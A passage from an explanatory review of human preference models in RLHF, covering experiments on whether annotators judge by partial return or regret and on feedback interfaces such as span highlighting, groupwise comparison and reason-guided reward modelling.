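This is good evidence against the idea that people simply add up the rewards in a clip. It is weaker evidence that they judge the quality of decisions, because the game involved no chance. Without chance, a clip has low regret exactly when the rewards along the way and the van's prospects at the end add up to a good total, so we can't tell from the data whether people cared about the decisions or the total. The participants also knew the rewards and had practised the task, whereas someone watching an unfamiliar robot arm may have little idea of its best next move.

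### Changing what people judge

If people can judge a clip in more than one way, researchers may be able to influence which way they use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery game. In one experiment, they showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. In others, they taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked some people which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage them to use partial return, and others which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to use regret.

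| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, could be chance |

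The groups that received training or a different question were very small. The tests also compare individual answers, up to 50 from each person. One person's answers are probably related, so the p-values may overstate how certain the results are. Still, the displayed numbers and the training had clear effects. What people judge seems to depend partly on the instructions, much as the borders around gambles affected what people chose in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiment.

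People leaned towards regret even without being trained in it. In the experiment with two games, the regret model fitted the control group's answers better than the partial-return model fitted the answers of people trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that this left less room for training in regret to have an effect, and that calculating regret tired people.

They also repeated the question experiment in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so good decisions didn't always lead to good prospects. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to draw attention to prospects, but the only statistically reliable shift was towards regret. With ten people per group, this is only weak evidence that participants were judging decisions.

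Getting people to follow a model doesn't guarantee a better inferred reward. After people learned to calculate partial return, their answers fitted the partial-return model well, but the inferred rewards were worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of partial return. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change a step's reward from −1 to +1 without changing which of two equally long clips has the higher total. With a reward of +1 per step, the van does best by never reaching its destination.

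### Smaller parts, larger groups

*DxHF* (2025) presents an interface that breaks two responses into individual claims so that annotators can compare them more easily. In a study with online participants, this made people's feedback more accurate, especially when they were unsure. Whole-response comparisons may therefore miss things that people would notice if they took one claim at a time. But these participants had the interface to help them, and people may not think in separate claims when they read an ordinary response.

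*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) collects both kinds of judgement. Annotators highlight the passages they like or dislike in two responses, explain why, comment on each response as a whole, and finally pick one. In principle, such data could show whether the overall choice follows from the marked passages. But annotators mark passages first and are told to think about their highlights before choosing, so someone who usually goes by a general impression might instead add up their judgements of those passages.

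If a feedback interface trains a robot better, that may reveal little about what people judge. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with an interface for comparing groups of behaviours and 21 minutes with one for comparing pairs. The group interface produced a better-trained robot in seven of the ten sessions, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Even if the advantage is real, it may come from collecting more preferences in the same time, which is the benefit the researchers emphasise.

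Asking people for their reasons is another way to learn more from each comparison. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a robot's paths around obstacles, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Adding the learned reward to the robot's original one raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The reasons show which features people say they care about, but Nayak and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people add up discounted rewards along each path.

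The same assumption matters when people rate a trajectory one segment at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies how the number of segments affects learning, and gives the example of annotators who mark each segment of a drive with a thumbs up or down. Its theory treats these marks as information about the reward within each segment. If people judge as they did in the delivery game, a driver who moves into the correct lane before a junction may get a thumbs up for making the later turn possible. The learner would then count the benefit twice, once for the lane change and again for the successful turn.

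An experiment could test for this by showing people the same stretch of driving with different endings. Some would see the lane change alone, some would see it followed by the turn, and others by a road closure that the driver couldn't have known about. Everyone would rate only the lane change. If people judge only what happens in that stretch, the ratings should be the same in all three groups. If they judge how things turn out, the road closure should lower the ratings, and if they judge the driver's decision, it shouldn't.
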